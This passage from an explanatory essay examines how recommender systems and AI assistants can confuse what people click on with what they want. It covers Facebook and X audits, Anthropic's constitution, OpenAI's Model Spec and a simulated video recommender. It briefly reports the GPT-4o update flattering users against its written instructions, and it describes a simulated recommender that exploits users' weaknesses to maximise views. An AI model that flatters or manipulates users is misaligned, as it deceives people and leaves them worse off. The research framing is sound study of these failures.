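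For 104 of the American users, they also recorded recent reactions and comments. Friends of the user's own race had written 44.7 per cent of the ten posts that users rated highest, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9 per cent of the ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on. Users' reactions and comments thus favoured friends of their own race more than their ratings did, although part of this skew may come from which posts Facebook had shown them.

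The laboratory experiments give better evidence about the cause than the Facebook audit. News Feed and People You May Know differ in many ways besides how hastily people use them, and the researchers couldn't inspect either algorithm. They also asked people to rate how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar they were with each suggested friend, so the two comparisons control for different things.

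The two audits also differ on the effect of ranking by stated preferences. Agan and colleagues' results suggest that it would reduce favouritism by race or religion, whereas Milli and colleagues found signs that it might increase favouritism by political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. In that case, an algorithm could be wrong about political favouritism if it had learned from labelled examples of racial favouritism that favouring one's own group is an automatic bias.

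### Correcting clicks with a few answers

Agan and colleagues suggested a remedy that needs only a small sample of stated preferences. A platform would ask some users what they want, learn which kinds of post people click on less often than their answers imply, and move those posts up for everyone. This resembles the optimistic scenario, because a few answers would make a much larger record of clicks usable. It works if the difference between what people click on and what they want follows a pattern that can be learned from the sample, and if their answers are a good guide to what they want.

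For cases where no behaviour or answer is free of bias, they suggested comparing a more automatic behaviour with a more deliberate one and extrapolating. For example, letting a video play is more automatic than commenting on it. This is a version of the comparison between actions and approval that Martin proposed.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared users' stated values, such as tradition or caring, with the values expressed in posts on X, formerly Twitter. The average rank correlations were positive for posts that users liked (0.25 for Democrats and 0.22 for Republicans) and reposted (0.41 and 0.28), but close to zero for posts they replied to (−0.07 and 0.06). Writing a reply takes more thought than liking a post, but people often reply to things they object to. A platform that gave replies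 more weight because they take more effort would move further from what its users say they value.

X may be doing something like this, since its published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Among 715 users, stated values correlated at 0.30 with the posts of accounts they followed but at −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted. In a replication, the correlation with promoted content was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The evidence about replies is thin because the researchers could analyse only 961 interactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of interactions. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test.

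### Written instructions

The nearest deployed counterpart to Armstrong's small labelled set is a document that describes in ordinary words how an assistant should behave. Its writers rely on the model having already learned what most of the words mean. Anthropic calls its document for Claude models a constitution. In the training method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers. These choices replace many of the human comparisons otherwise used to fit the reward model.

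The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains aims instead of listing rules, and it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their everyday senses. It treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. To apply this standard, Claude has to work out which of a particular person's wants would remain after reflection. That requires much the same distinction between wants and mistakes that Armstrong hoped an AI could learn from a few labels.

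OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged flattery. The GPT-4o update flattered users anyway, which shows that a clear instruction can fail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. The failure is weak evidence about whether the model understood the instruction, because other rewards may have outweighed it.

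A better test would use situations that the document doesn't mention. Suppose the woman who takes the useless drug asks an assistant to remind her to take it every day. The assistant can't work out from general instructions to be honest and respect people's choices whether she believes in the drug or likes its side-effects. An assistant that had grasped the distinction might ask her, while one that had learned only a style of responding might always agree or always lecture. Researchers could find out whether the document made the difference by comparing models trained with and without it, but otherwise trained the same way.

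Instructions that apply to everyone also have to allow for differences between people. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, describe a dilemma in which leaving people's choices alone does little to correct their mistakes, but nudging everyone the same way requires assuming what is good for all of them. A rule against praising weak work would protect the restaurateur but might discourage a beginner who wanted encouragement to continue.

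### A platform that knows the difference

When recommender systems and assistants fail to learn what people want, their failures don't show what a few well-chosen labels could do. A platform may record millions of clicks, but these aren't labels in Armstrong's sense, because nobody marks them as wants or mistakes. More clicks reveal more of people's policies, which are not enough to determine their preferences. Assistants do receive human judgments, far more than Armstrong had in mind, but a labeller who picks the better of two answers doesn't say whether the other answer appealed to a want or a weakness.

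A recommender system may also fail because of the company's objective. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* notes that social media platforms depend on users' attention for advertising revenue. If a platform ranks angry posts highly, its algorithm may have wrongly inferred a preference from users' anger, or the company may be profiting from that anger.

Gorman and Armstrong separated these possibilities in a simulation of a video recommender. Each simulated user had five numbers describing preferences, such as genre, and five describing irrationalities, such as susceptibility to cliff-hangers. The chance that a user watched a video to the end was

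exp(−Δ*R*² − Δ*p*²),

where Δ*R* is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ*p* is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Only a match with the preferences benefited the user, who gained 10 − 100Δ*R*² from watching, compared with 0 for doing something else.

Suppose one video has Δ*R*² = 0.05 and Δ*p*² = 0.5, and another has Δ*R*² = 0.2 and Δ*p*² = 0.1. The user has a 58 per cent chance of finishing the first and gains 5 points by watching it. She has a 74 per cent chance of finishing the second and loses 10 points by watching it. A recommender that maximises only completed views will choose the second, however accurately it models her preferences.

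In the full simulation, one recommender knew its users' preferences and irrationalities perfectly and used that knowledge to maximise completed views. It got a completed view about 77 per cent of the time and left users worse off by about 2.4 points on average. A recommender that chose the videos closest to users' preferences got a completed view only about 46 per cent of the time but left them about 3 points better off. Another began with no knowledge of its users and moved towards the first recommender's behaviour as it learned from what they watched, so an outsider who saw only the recommendations would have had trouble telling it from the first.
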